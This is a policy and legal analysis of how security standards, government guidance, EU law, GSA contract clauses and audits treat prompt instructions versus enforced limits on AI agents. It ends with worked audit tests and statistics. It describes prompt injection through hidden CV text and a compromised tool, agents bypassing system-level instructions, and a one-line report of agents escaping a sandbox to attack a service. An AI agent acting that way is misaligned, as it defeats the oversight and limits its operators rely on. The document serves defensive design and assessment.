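US federal agencies must choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53 (fifth revision, 2020). Control AC-3, "Access Enforcement", requires an agency to "enforce approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources". Control PL-4, "Rules of Behavior", requires the agency to give people written rules on their "responsibilities and expected behavior" and to get their documented agreement before letting them into the system. NIST's summary tables mark AC-3 as a control that the computer system normally carries out, and PL-4 as one that the organisation carries out. Even the least sensitive federal systems need both, so an agency can't make up for missing access limits by having its staff sign more rules.

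A companion document, SP 800-53A, lets assessors examine documents, interview people and run tests. For AC-3, an assessor tests the mechanism, for instance by logging in as a clerk and trying to open a file reserved for managers. For PL-4, the assessor reads the rules, looks for the signed agreements and interviews people who signed them. The assessor may also test how the agency distributes and updates the rules, but none of these steps measures how often staff break the rules.

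The catalogue also has a control, AC-25, that calls for the reference monitor Anderson proposed in 1972, which must be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". However, NIST leaves AC-25 out of its standard sets of controls, even the set for high-impact systems. An agency can therefore satisfy AC-3 with an enforcement mechanism that is too large for anyone to verify completely.

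The HIPAA Security Rule, part of US health privacy law, similarly separates administrative safeguards from technical ones. It binds hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. Administrative safeguards include staff training and penalties for employees who break the rules, and an investigator can check them in policies, training records and disciplinary files. Technical safeguards concern the technology that protects electronic records, and an investigator can check them in a system's settings and access logs.

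One technical safeguard requires systems to allow access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights. An agent is a software program, so a hospital doesn't have to decide whether the agent resembles an employee. If the agent's credential opens every patient's chart, a prompt telling it to open only one does not narrow its access.

A technical safeguard can still depend on people. M.D. Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, lost patient data in 2012 and 2013 when a thief stole an unencrypted laptop and two people lost unencrypted USB drives. The centre had given its staff encryption tools, trained them and told them to encrypt portable devices. The Department of Health and Human Services fined it $4.3 million, partly because the Security Rule requires a "mechanism" for encryption. In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals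 court, threw out the fine. It held that the centre had a mechanism, and that the regulation set no standard for how effective the mechanism had to be.

A law that required agents to have "a mechanism" for limiting payments could have the same problem. A supplier might build a limit-checking tool, instruct the agent to call it before each refund and claim to have complied, even though the agent could skip the call.

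### Where does a prompt belong?

A prompt resembles a rule of behaviour because it describes expected conduct in ordinary language and works only if the reader follows it. But PL-4 applies to individuals who can read and agree to the rules, and HIPAA's penalties depend on employees wanting to avoid discipline. A model may output "I agree", but that doesn't give anyone a way to hold it responsible.

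Engineers, however, handle a prompt much as they handle software. They keep it in a file, record each change and send the same version to every copy of the agent. An assessor might therefore classify it under CM-6, the SP 800-53 control on configuration settings, and compare the live prompt with the approved one. An assessor who checks a firewall's settings this way learns which connections it will refuse, but checking a prompt confirms only that the approved wording is in place, not that the agent will follow it.

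These two classifications can coexist if they serve different purposes. The shop should control changes to its prompt, because deleting "never refund more than $500" makes the agent more dangerous. But the prompt should not count toward AC-3, which NIST says covers both users and processes that act on their behalf. The assessor can test the limit by using the agent's credential to send a $5,000 refund request directly to the payment system, bypassing the model. If the request goes through, the shop has not enforced the limit.

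NIST could settle the matter in a *control overlay* for agents. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with supplementary guidance, adapted from a standard set. The overlay for agents could state that a system prompt never counts as access enforcement, or explain when a model-based check does.

That overlay does not exist yet. NIST plans one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but had listed no draft for agents by October 20, 2026, when it renamed the project to follow an executive order. Until NIST publishes one, agencies have to work out for themselves how the general catalogue applies.

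The overlays will also be about security, meaning the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They will be better suited to stopping an attacker from stealing records through an agent than to stopping an agent from misreading the refund policy and overpaying an honest customer. A shop could follow a security overlay closely and still have no limit on such mistakes.

### The Five Eyes guidance

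The most prominent government advice on agents comes from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on May 1, 2026. Its advice on guardrails, aimed mainly at vendors and the companies that operate agents, puts several kinds of control in one list:

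- explicit "do-not-do" rules;
- hard constraints, such as lists of forbidden actions and safety policies at the interface between programs;
- "constraints and guardrails that agents cannot override";
- a mixture of filters, from fixed rules to machine learning;
- a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run.

A do-not-do rule is an instructed control if the deployer puts it in the prompt. The hard constraints are enforced controls, and the second agent is a model-based check. The agencies do not rank these three controls or explain when one could replace another. They also do not define "cannot override". A payment limit and a fallible guard model might both qualify, because the agent cannot skip either.

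Other passages give reasons to prefer enforcement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives". They call strict least privilege "critical" and want a central policy service to check the agent's authority on every request. They also advise companies to prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs.

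The advice on human approval is the most useful for distinguishing the two kinds of control. The system's designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, rather than leave that decision to the agent. If the shop's prompt tells the agent to consult a supervisor about any refund that seems unusual, the shop has not followed this advice, because the agent decides what counts as unusual. Writing "ask a supervisor before any refund above $200" might satisfy it, because the shop has chosen the threshold. But another recommendation is to *prevent* agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior approval. If a $5,000 refund counts as high-impact, the written instruction would not be enough, and the shop would need software that holds the payment until a supervisor approves it.

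Enforcement alone would not satisfy the agencies either. They describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The permissions work as configured, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. An assessor who checked only whether the permissions were enforced would miss that they were far too broad.

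The guidance is not law, and its disclaimer describes it as general material that readers should not rely on as legal advice. A plaintiff could still cite it to show that a company should have known about hard constraints by May 2026. That argument would be harder to make because the guidance does not rank the items in its list, so the company could reply that it had followed the first one. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies that already let agents issue refunds or change production systems may not be following that advice.

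### Singapore's preference for system-level controls

Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws the distinction more clearly. In its description of an agent's parts, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026; version published May 20, updated June 5) lists the system prompt under "instructions" and access controls, guardrails and human approvals under "controls".

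IMDA also distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, what it can do, from its *autonomy*, its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. Tools and permissions determine the action-space, while instructions and human involvement determine the autonomy. In these terms, the shop's prompt reduces the agent's autonomy, but a $5,000 refund stays within its action-space unless the payment system blocks it.

The clearest ranking of the two kinds of control is in IMDA's case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through chat applications. IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval through system-level controls "where possible" and to prefer these to safeguards in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". It then advises them to test the restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions. The new version of the framework adds an overview of structural,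 rule-based and prompt-layer controls and how to choose among them.

The words "where possible" allow for vague rules that no exact check can enforce. They also leave unclear whether cost can make a control impossible, so a small shop might consider a control impossible when its supplier merely charges extra for it.

IMDA's voluntary framework describes a way to match controls to the stakes. Dayos, a business-software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent "does not touch" the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software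 releases.

Even in that arrangement, "does not touch" could mean that the agent has no permission to change security settings, or that its instructions tell it to leave them alone. Dayos's tiers show how much freedom the company intends to give the agent, but an assessor would still have to find out what keeps the agent within its tier.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI, and independent auditors can certify companies that adopt it. Its annex lists 38 controls, grouped by subjects such as policies, data, the AI system life cycle, and relations with suppliers and customers. An older information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, has sorted its controls into organisational, people, physical and technological categories since 2022. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such division, so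 its structure would not lead an auditor to ask whether a control sits inside or outside the model.

The standard requires a company to assess its own risks, choose how to treat them and explain which of the listed controls it uses. The shop could record that its agent might pay too much, choose to treat that risk with a prompt and regular testing, and have its managers accept the remaining risk. An auditor could question whether the shop had assessed the risk properly, but could not cite a clause that rules out relying on a prompt. AIUC-1, the standard on which one insurer bases its cover for agents, is more specific because it requires companies to restrict unsafe tool calls.

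A customer can infer from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that the company has a process for managing AI, but not that its payment system rejects large refunds. Certifying a process is a reasonable purpose for a management standard, and becomes a problem only if an insurer or buyer accepts the certificate as proof of a particular limit.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and most of its rules have applied since August 2, 2026. Its duties on risk management, human oversight and robustness do not apply yet, and they cover only *high-risk* systems, such as AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and some safety components of regulated products. The shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, but a recruiter's agent that scores CVs would, so the candidate who hides instructions in a CV is a good test of the Act.

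Article 9, on risk management, ranks measures in an order similar to the one for machine guards. The provider (the company that develops the system) must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as "technically feasible". It must then add suitable controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Article 9 does not say whether a prompt counts as design. A provider could argue that it does, as a supplier might in a design defect case. The better reply is that the article requires providers to reduce risk as far as is feasible. If the provider can stop the agent from rejecting a candidate until a recruiter confirms the decision, only instructing the agent to wait leaves a risk that the provider could have reduced. The provider could still answer with evidence that its prompt almost never failed.

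Article 14, on human oversight, is harder to satisfy with instructions to the model. The people who oversee a system must, where appropriate and proportionate, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. A message asking the model to stop is a weak way to do this because the model might continue, whereas the surrounding software can block further tool calls. Oversight measures may be built into the system, left to the deployer, or both, so the article does not require software to hold every decision for approval.

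Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires systems to be resilient to errors, through "technical and organisational measures", and to attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. Security measures must suit the risks and, where appropriate, address inputs designed to make the model err. Hidden text in a CV fits that description. A prompt that tells the model to ignore such text is one possible measure, but the article sets no failure rate for judging whether it is adequate.

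The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, changed when the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems start to apply. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as machinery.

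One reason for the delay was a lack of *harmonised standards*, the technical documents that turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The drafters could still specify, without any change to the Act, that certain high-risk actions need a control outside the model.

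Once the high-risk duties apply, a breach of such a requirement might also lead a court to presume, under the EU liability directive, that the product was defective. This would help somebody injured by a machine more than a rejected job applicant, because the directive does not cover lost opportunities.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including the remote processing a product needs to function. It could therefore apply to an agent installed on a company's computers, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and the design requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

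The manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks determines which of those requirements, set out in Annex I, apply. Where they apply, the product must have a secure default configuration, limit the ways attackers can reach it and reduce the impact of an incident. It must also protect against unauthorised access through "appropriate control mechanisms", such as authentication and access management. A prompt could not replace an access management system, so a supplier would need a control outside the model to meet that requirement.

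Products must also reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If regulators counted every model's susceptibility to prompt injection as such a vulnerability, suppliers might be unable to sell any agent, since nobody has a complete fix. It would be more workable for regulators to consider what an attacker can achieve. They could treat it as a nuisance if a hidden instruction makes an agent write a strange summary, but as a vulnerability if it can make the agent send out a customer's files. The supplier could reduce that vulnerability by limiting where the agent can send data.

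The Act concerns cybersecurity, so it would do little about an agent that deletes the wrong folder with no attacker involved. Its secure-default requirement may still help, because a supplier that ships an agent with narrow permissions to protect it from attackers also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes.

### How the instruments compare

The last column of the table is an interpretation of each text, and a regulator or court could disagree.

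| Instrument | Is it binding? | Does it separate the two kinds of control? | Could a prompt alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes, for US federal systems | Yes, through access enforcement and rules of behaviour | No |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Yes, for US hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Yes, through technical and administrative safeguards | No, for access to patient records |
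| NIST overlays for agents | No draft listed by October 20, 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners' guidance | No | It recommends both without ranking them | No, if the company follows all of it |
| IMDA framework | No | Yes, with a preference for system-level approval controls | Only where a system-level control is not possible |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | No | Possibly, if the company's risk assessment supports it |
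| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly, by putting design ahead of information for deployers | Probably not, where a more effective control is feasible |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, with design requirements from December 2027 | Partly, by requiring mechanisms against unauthorised access | No, where the access requirement applies |

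## What do government buyers require of agents?

A voluntary standard binds a supplier once a customer writes it into a contract, and governments sign very large contracts. In the 1980s the US Defense Department used its buying power to press manufacturers to build enforced access controls into commercial computers. It published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and revised it in 1985. One stated purpose was to help officials specify security requirements when they bought computers.

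### The Orange Book

Vendors submitted products to a centre at the National Security Agency, where evaluators placed each one in one of seven classes.

| Class | What the system had to do |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing (the class for products that failed to reach a higher one) |
| C1 | Let users keep other users out of their files |
| C2 | Identify each person individually, record what they did, and clear old data from memory before reusing it |
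| B1 | Label files by sensitivity and block access by people without the right clearance |
| B2 | Follow a formal model of the security policy, and come with a search for hidden channels through which data could leak |
| B3 | Check every access with a mechanism that is tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test |
| A1 | The same as B3, with a mathematical verification of the design |

Every class above D relied on software that users could not choose to skip. In the C classes, the owner of a file decided who else could open it. From B1 upwards, the system also compared labels, so a general could not share a secret file with an uncleared clerk. B3 adopted the three conditions Anderson had set in 1972. A1 required the same protection as B3, with stronger evidence that it worked.

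The *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987) made C2 the minimum for government computers whose users had different rights to see classified or sensitive information. Agencies had five years to comply, which gave the policy its slogan, "C2 by '92".

Few products were ready in time, and an agency that insisted on a rated product would often have had to buy an old one. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) describes the evaluations as slow and expensive for commercial vendors. Lipner had led a Digital Equipment Corporation project to build an A1 system, which the company cancelled in 1990 after most of a decade's work. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in 1995, three years after the deadline, when its successor was already on sale. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and received the rating in late 1999, a few months before Microsoft released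 Windows 2000.

The criteria also suited standalone computers, which were going out of use. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* notes that the seven classes were explicitly meant for such systems. The 1995 rating for Windows NT covered only machines without a network connection, although most offices were by then connecting theirs. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) objected that the Orange Book concentrated on keeping information secret and paid too little attention to keeping it correct. Even its protection of secrets had gaps because, according to *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), nobody found a practical way to eliminate covert channels, through which a program can leak a secret by, for example, changing how busy the disk is.

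The US government eventually replaced the Orange Book with an international scheme, the Common Criteria. The Orange Book wasn't a complete failure, because individual logins and audit records are now ordinary features of operating systems, though commercial customers might have demanded them anyway.

A scheme like this would be even harder to apply to agents, because developers replace their models every few months. A grade for a whole agent would go out of date with the next model, but a limit in the payment system would not. A buyer can therefore avoid much of the Orange Book's delay by specifying limits on particular actions in its own systems instead of having the whole agent graded.

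### What GSA's first draft required

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US agencies can buy from. In March 2026 it released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (552.239-7001, dated February 2026). Suppose a passport office wanted to buy a refund agent under that draft, with refunds limited to $500 per applicant.

The contractor would have had to protect government data with "reasonable technical, administrative, physical, and organizational safeguards" and keep it separate from other customers' data using "access controls, policy enforcement points, labeling, and/or encryption mechanisms". A policy enforcement point is software that applies a rule to each request, so the drafters clearly knew what an enforced control was, but they required one only to protect data. The passport office's agent could have had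 excellent controls on access to its files while its only safeguard against issuing a $5,000 refund was a sentence in its prompt.

Another paragraph would have provided the office with tools to detect and reject personal information entered into the system, and let the government control their settings. This is close to an enforced limit set by the buyer, but it would have covered only personal information, and only where the contractor already had such tools.

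The draft's paragraph on human oversight required the contractor to provide "a means" for the government to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it had done. If the system used "agentic processes", the draft also required a summary of the steps between input and output, including decision points, the choice of model and the sources consulted. A summary might help the office find out why a refund went wrong, but it would not have stopped the payment. A summary written by the model may also be less reliable than a log kept by the payment system. The "means" to intervene could be a button that blocks tool calls or a chat box for telling the agent to stop.

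The draft required the contractor to disclose, within 30 days of the award, every AI system it used in performing the contract. On request, the contractor also had to supply documents on, for example, the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". An official who already knew the difference between enforced and instructed controls could have used these provisions to find out which program rejects large refunds, but the draft did not require anyone to do so.

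The contractor had to report a confirmed or suspected incident to the contracting officer and to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of discovering it. It then had to send daily updates until it resolved the incident, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. The report had to cover the nature of the incident, the data affected, the repairs and the steps to prevent a repeat. The contractor did not have to say whether the failed limit was in a prompt or in software.

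The draft defined an incident as federal information security law does, so the term would cover a leak of passport records after a prompt injection. It might not cover a mistaken overpayment unless the office had made the $500 limit part of a security policy.

Another duty in the draft could have helped, because it required the contractor to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". If a supplier moved the refund limit from the payment software into the prompt, the office could argue that the supplier had weakened a constraint. The supplier might reply that the limit was still $500 and that its new model followed prompts very well. The draft gave no way to settle that argument, and the office might not have heard about the change until it had been in use for a week.

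### From the draft to the October clause

GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, in an update called Refresh 31. Industry objected, and on March 26 GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA had postponed the clause to Refresh 32 and extended the comment period to April 3.

On June 17 GSA published a revised draft with a narrower title that refers to safeguarding data in large language models. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the draft kept the 72-hour incident reports and the oversight of agentic processes. The draft no longer covered models built into common products such as word processors, or models incidental to a contract.

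GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a *class deviation*, which lets an agency depart from its regulations before finishing formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), officials could use the clause at once, and it took effect on October 19. GSA scheduled it for the catalogue on November 6, now as part of Refresh 34, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause expressly covers agentic systems that an agency buys, as well as document and productivity tools that use a language model.

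Contractors must still give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, and report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. Wiley explains that the contractor must also supply guidance, documentation and "technical capability" where compliance depends on how the agency configures the model. That duty could help the passport office set up a limit outside the model, if the clause required that limit.

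The government may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed a performance problem. But to stop the agent quickly, the passport office needs to be able to cancel the credential the agent uses to reach the payment system, because a contractual right to suspend an agent does not itself stop it.

Much of the public argument was about "unbiased AI principles", which a 2025 executive order requires of any model that agencies buy. Several commenters objected to that language in the drafts. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomes the removal of most of it and calls the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". The final clause instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy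 and objectivity.

Nobody can write an exact check for objectivity, so reasonable efforts are probably the most a contract can demand. A refund limit can be checked exactly, so a contract could require it outright. GSA wrote three drafts of a vague rule about model output but no exact rule about what agents may do.

A stricter clause could also drive suppliers away, as the Orange Book's evaluations did. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that several parts of even the final version could keep technology companies out of the public sector. A limit on payments should burden suppliers less than most of the clause, since the agency can often build the limit into its own payment system.

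### The budget office's memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells agencies how to use and buy AI. Its memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Where practicable, agencies must provide human oversight and an appropriate "fail-safe" that minimises the risk of significant harm.

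An agent that decides disability claims would be high-impact, but one that refunds passport fees probably would not. For the disability agent, a fail-safe could be software that holds every refusal until an official confirms it. A prompt telling the agent to refer doubtful cases to a person fits the term poorly, though an agency might argue that it qualifies. In engineering, a fail-safe leaves a system in a safe state when part of it fails, and if that part is the model, it can't be relied on to follow the prompt.

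A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers procurement, mostly how to protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and monitor performance. It also encourages agencies to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. This notice matters for enforced limits because a new refund tool, for example, could reach the payment system by a route the old limit does not cover.

M-26-04 (December 2025), which carries out the executive order on unbiased AI, is the memorandum that comes closest to distinguishing enforced from instructed controls. Agencies that buy a language model must obtain basic documents, such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They may also seek more detailed disclosures, including about "enterprise-level controls". That phrase would cover both an administrator's permission settings and a box for editing the system prompt. A vendor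 could truthfully list both without saying which one the agent can disregard.

None of the three memoranda requires an agency to find out how an agent's limits are enforced, and neither did GSA's February draft. Federal agencies must still follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, which treats access enforcement as separate from rules of behaviour. An official who reads the catalogue alongside the memoranda could insist on a limit enforced outside the model, but nothing in the memoranda or the contract clause alone would prompt an official to do so.

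European buyers have little more guidance. The European Commission's community of public buyers updated its model contract clauses for AI in March 2025. The clauses have one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The high-risk version follows the AI Act, so it requires suppliers to design systems that people can oversee. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Both documents cover AI in general, and a buyer of agents would have to work out what oversight means for a system that can make hundreds of tool calls before anyone checks.

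### Limits that the vendor controls

GSA's first draft would also have restricted some controls. It would have licensed the government to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the contractor's or AI provider's "discretionary policies". The draft counted any "action produced by the AI System" as an output, so the ban on refusals would have covered an agent's tool calls as well as its answers.

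The draft added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that training produces. A vendor would therefore have had to switch off a filter outside the model that blocked requests, but apparently could have left in place any reluctance trained into the model. The draft thus restricted a vendor's enforced controls more than its safety training. It would not have affected the passport office's $500 limit, because that limit is the government's own policy.

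Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the draft as following the government's public break with Anthropic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

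A federal appeals court upheld that designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

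GSA had by then moved away from its first position. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and dropped the ban on refusals. Even so, a buyer who accepts the Pentagon's argument will care who can change a control as well as whether the agent can skip it.

| Control on a government agent | Who can change it? | Does it still hold if the vendor changes the model? |
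|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | The vendor | Not necessarily |
| A filter on the vendor's servers | The vendor | Yes, unless the vendor changes the filter too |
| A limit in the agency's prompt | The agency | Not necessarily |
| A limit in the agency's payment system | The agency | Yes |

When an agency writes a spending limit in a prompt, whether the agent obeys depends on a model that the vendor trained and can replace. An agency worried about a vendor's influence therefore has an extra reason to put the limit in its own payment system, where it would hold even if the vendor had tampered with the model. The SEC took a similar position on trading in 2010, when it required a broker's checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

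That arrangement protects the agency much more than the public, because an agency that controls a limit can also remove it. Anthropic wanted its restrictions because of what the government itself might do. If a contract gave agencies sole control over every limit, only the law and officials' own restraint would be left to prevent the uses that worried Anthropic. This matters a great deal for surveillance and weapons but hardly at all for passport refunds, where the agency and the public both want the limit to hold.

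Agencies also cannot always enforce controls themselves, because some tools run on the vendor's servers. The passport office could still enforce its refund limit in its own payment system. But it could not itself block a web search on the vendor's servers that revealed an applicant's details, so it would have to rely on the vendor's filter or keep those details from the agent.

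## Can an auditor verify that a control is enforced?

An agency that relies on a vendor's filter, or an insurer that charges less for an enforced limit, has to trust that the control works or find someone to check it. A limit on payments is fairly easy to check, because an assessor can try to make a forbidden payment. Measuring how often a model follows its prompt takes far more work, and whoever pays the assessor may not want a thorough search for failures.

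### Assessing the refund agent

Suppose the shop has told its insurer that its agent cannot refund more than $500, and the insurer sends an assessor. A gateway applies the limit by checking every call to the refund tool.

The assessor starts at the payment system and lists everything that can send money out. If she started from the shop's own description of the agent, she would find only the routes the shop remembered. The payment records show refunds from the refund tool, the staff tills, and an overnight program that repays customers for cancelled orders.

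She then checks the permissions on the agent's credential, which let it look up orders, request refunds and cancel orders. Cancelling isn't in the shop's design document, because a developer added that tool later to save staff time.

The configuration records show which version of the rule is live, who can change it, and whether the gateway blocks forbidden calls or only logs them. The auditor also needs to know what happens if the check crashes. The airline checks that Reddy and colleagues built let requests through in that case, so she disables the shop's check in a test copy and confirms that refunds stop.

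Finally, she uses the agent's credential to send requests straight to the tools, with no model involved.

| Request | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $500.00 | Paid | The limit allows what it should |
| Refund $500.01 | Refused | The gateway applies the limit |
| Refund $5,000, sent to the payment system directly | Refused | The agent's credential works only through the gateway |
| Refund $300 twice at the same moment on one order | Both paid | The gateway approved the second request before it had recorded the first |
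| Cancel a delivered order worth $5,000 | Repaid in full overnight | The limit does not cover cancellations |

An assessor who tested only single refunds would have passed this shop. The gateway enforces its rule, but the agent can still pay out $5,000 by cancelling an order the customer has already received. The shop can fix both faults by moving the limit into the payment system, keeping a running total there for each order, and holding larger repayments for staff to review. The assessor then repeats all five requests.

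The auditor's refused requests should also appear in the gateway's log. If they don't, she can't rely on the log for earlier months. Even if they do, a log without refusals is ambiguous, because the agent may never have requested too large a refund. The payment records are better evidence, since a single completed refund of $1,900 that began with the agent would prove a gap exists.

This method works less well for an agent that writes and runs its own code, because nobody can list every program it might write. The assessor can test which addresses the sandbox lets code reach and which credentials the code can read. But if she finds no way out of the sandbox, one may still exist. OpenAI's agents found a way out of theirs before they attacked Hugging Face.

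### How many trials does a prompt need?

An assessor can learn a lot about a gateway from five requests because she can also read its rule, which is short enough to meet Anderson's size condition. If the control is an instruction in a prompt, she can only count how often it fails.

Suppose a supplier claims that its agent exceeds the limit in at most one conversation in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the assessor needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

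n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

A handy approximation is to divide three by the claimed rate. A single failure raises the number considerably.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that exceeds the limit once in 2,000 conversations, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A worse agent can also pass by luck. One that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing, so a supplier that repeated the test 14 times would probably get at least one clean run. The assessor therefore needs the results of every run, including the failed ones.

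Proving that a prompt is good enough may cost more than replacing it with an enforced control. In the earlier calculation for the shop, the payment check paid for itself if the agent failed more than once in 15,000 conversations. Showing that the agent fails less often than that takes about 45,000 trials without a failure. At an invented price of ten cents each, the trials would cost $4,500, as much as the check costs in a year. A supplier with 1,000 customers could divide the expense among them, but only if they all used the same model, tools and prompt.

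The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conversations the agent will have, so an auditor learns almost nothing about how the agent responds to attacks from 3,000 polite messages about broken kettles. A test with hostile messages is better, but its result depends partly on how inventive the testers were.

A model-based check needs both kinds of assessment. A few direct requests can establish that every refund passes through the guard model, but only statistics can show how often the guard is wrong about them. The guard that Shang and colleagues trained let through 8.2% of 535 hostile episodes, which puts the true rate for similar episodes at roughly 6% to 11%. A few hundred trials can therefore be enough to reject a guard, but confirming a claimed miss rate of one attack in 1,000 takes thousands. The assessor also needs a sample of honest refunds to check that the guard doesn't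 stop attacks simply by blocking everything.

Sensiba, a firm that audits against AIUC-1, the agent standard that one insurer uses, says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent then faces thousands of adversarial prompts. The strength of the test evidence depends on how many prompts test each rule. If testers spread 3,000 prompts evenly over 30 rules, each rule gets 100 prompts, and a result with no failures supports only the claim that each rule fails less than about 3% of the time. The vendor also chooses which agent to submit, so a customer should check that the certificate covers the agent it is buying.

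### What lapses after the assessment

Some companies change their agents' models, tools or permissions every week. Each change undermines different parts of an assessment.

| Change | Limit in the payment system | Measured failure rate of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Still holds | Lapses |
| Rewritten prompt | Still holds | Lapses |
| New tool | Needs a check for new routes | Lapses, because the model now has another option |
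| Wider permissions | Needs a check for new routes | Still holds, but a failure may cost more |
| Update to the payment software | Needs a retest | Still holds |

The shop can run the five direct requests automatically after every change, since they involve no model and cost almost nothing. But they cover only the routes on the list, so someone also has to compare the agent's current permissions with those the assessor saw. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls, and includes quarterly retests of the agents. Quarterly testing is frequent for an audit, but an agent that changes weekly could change a dozen times between tests.

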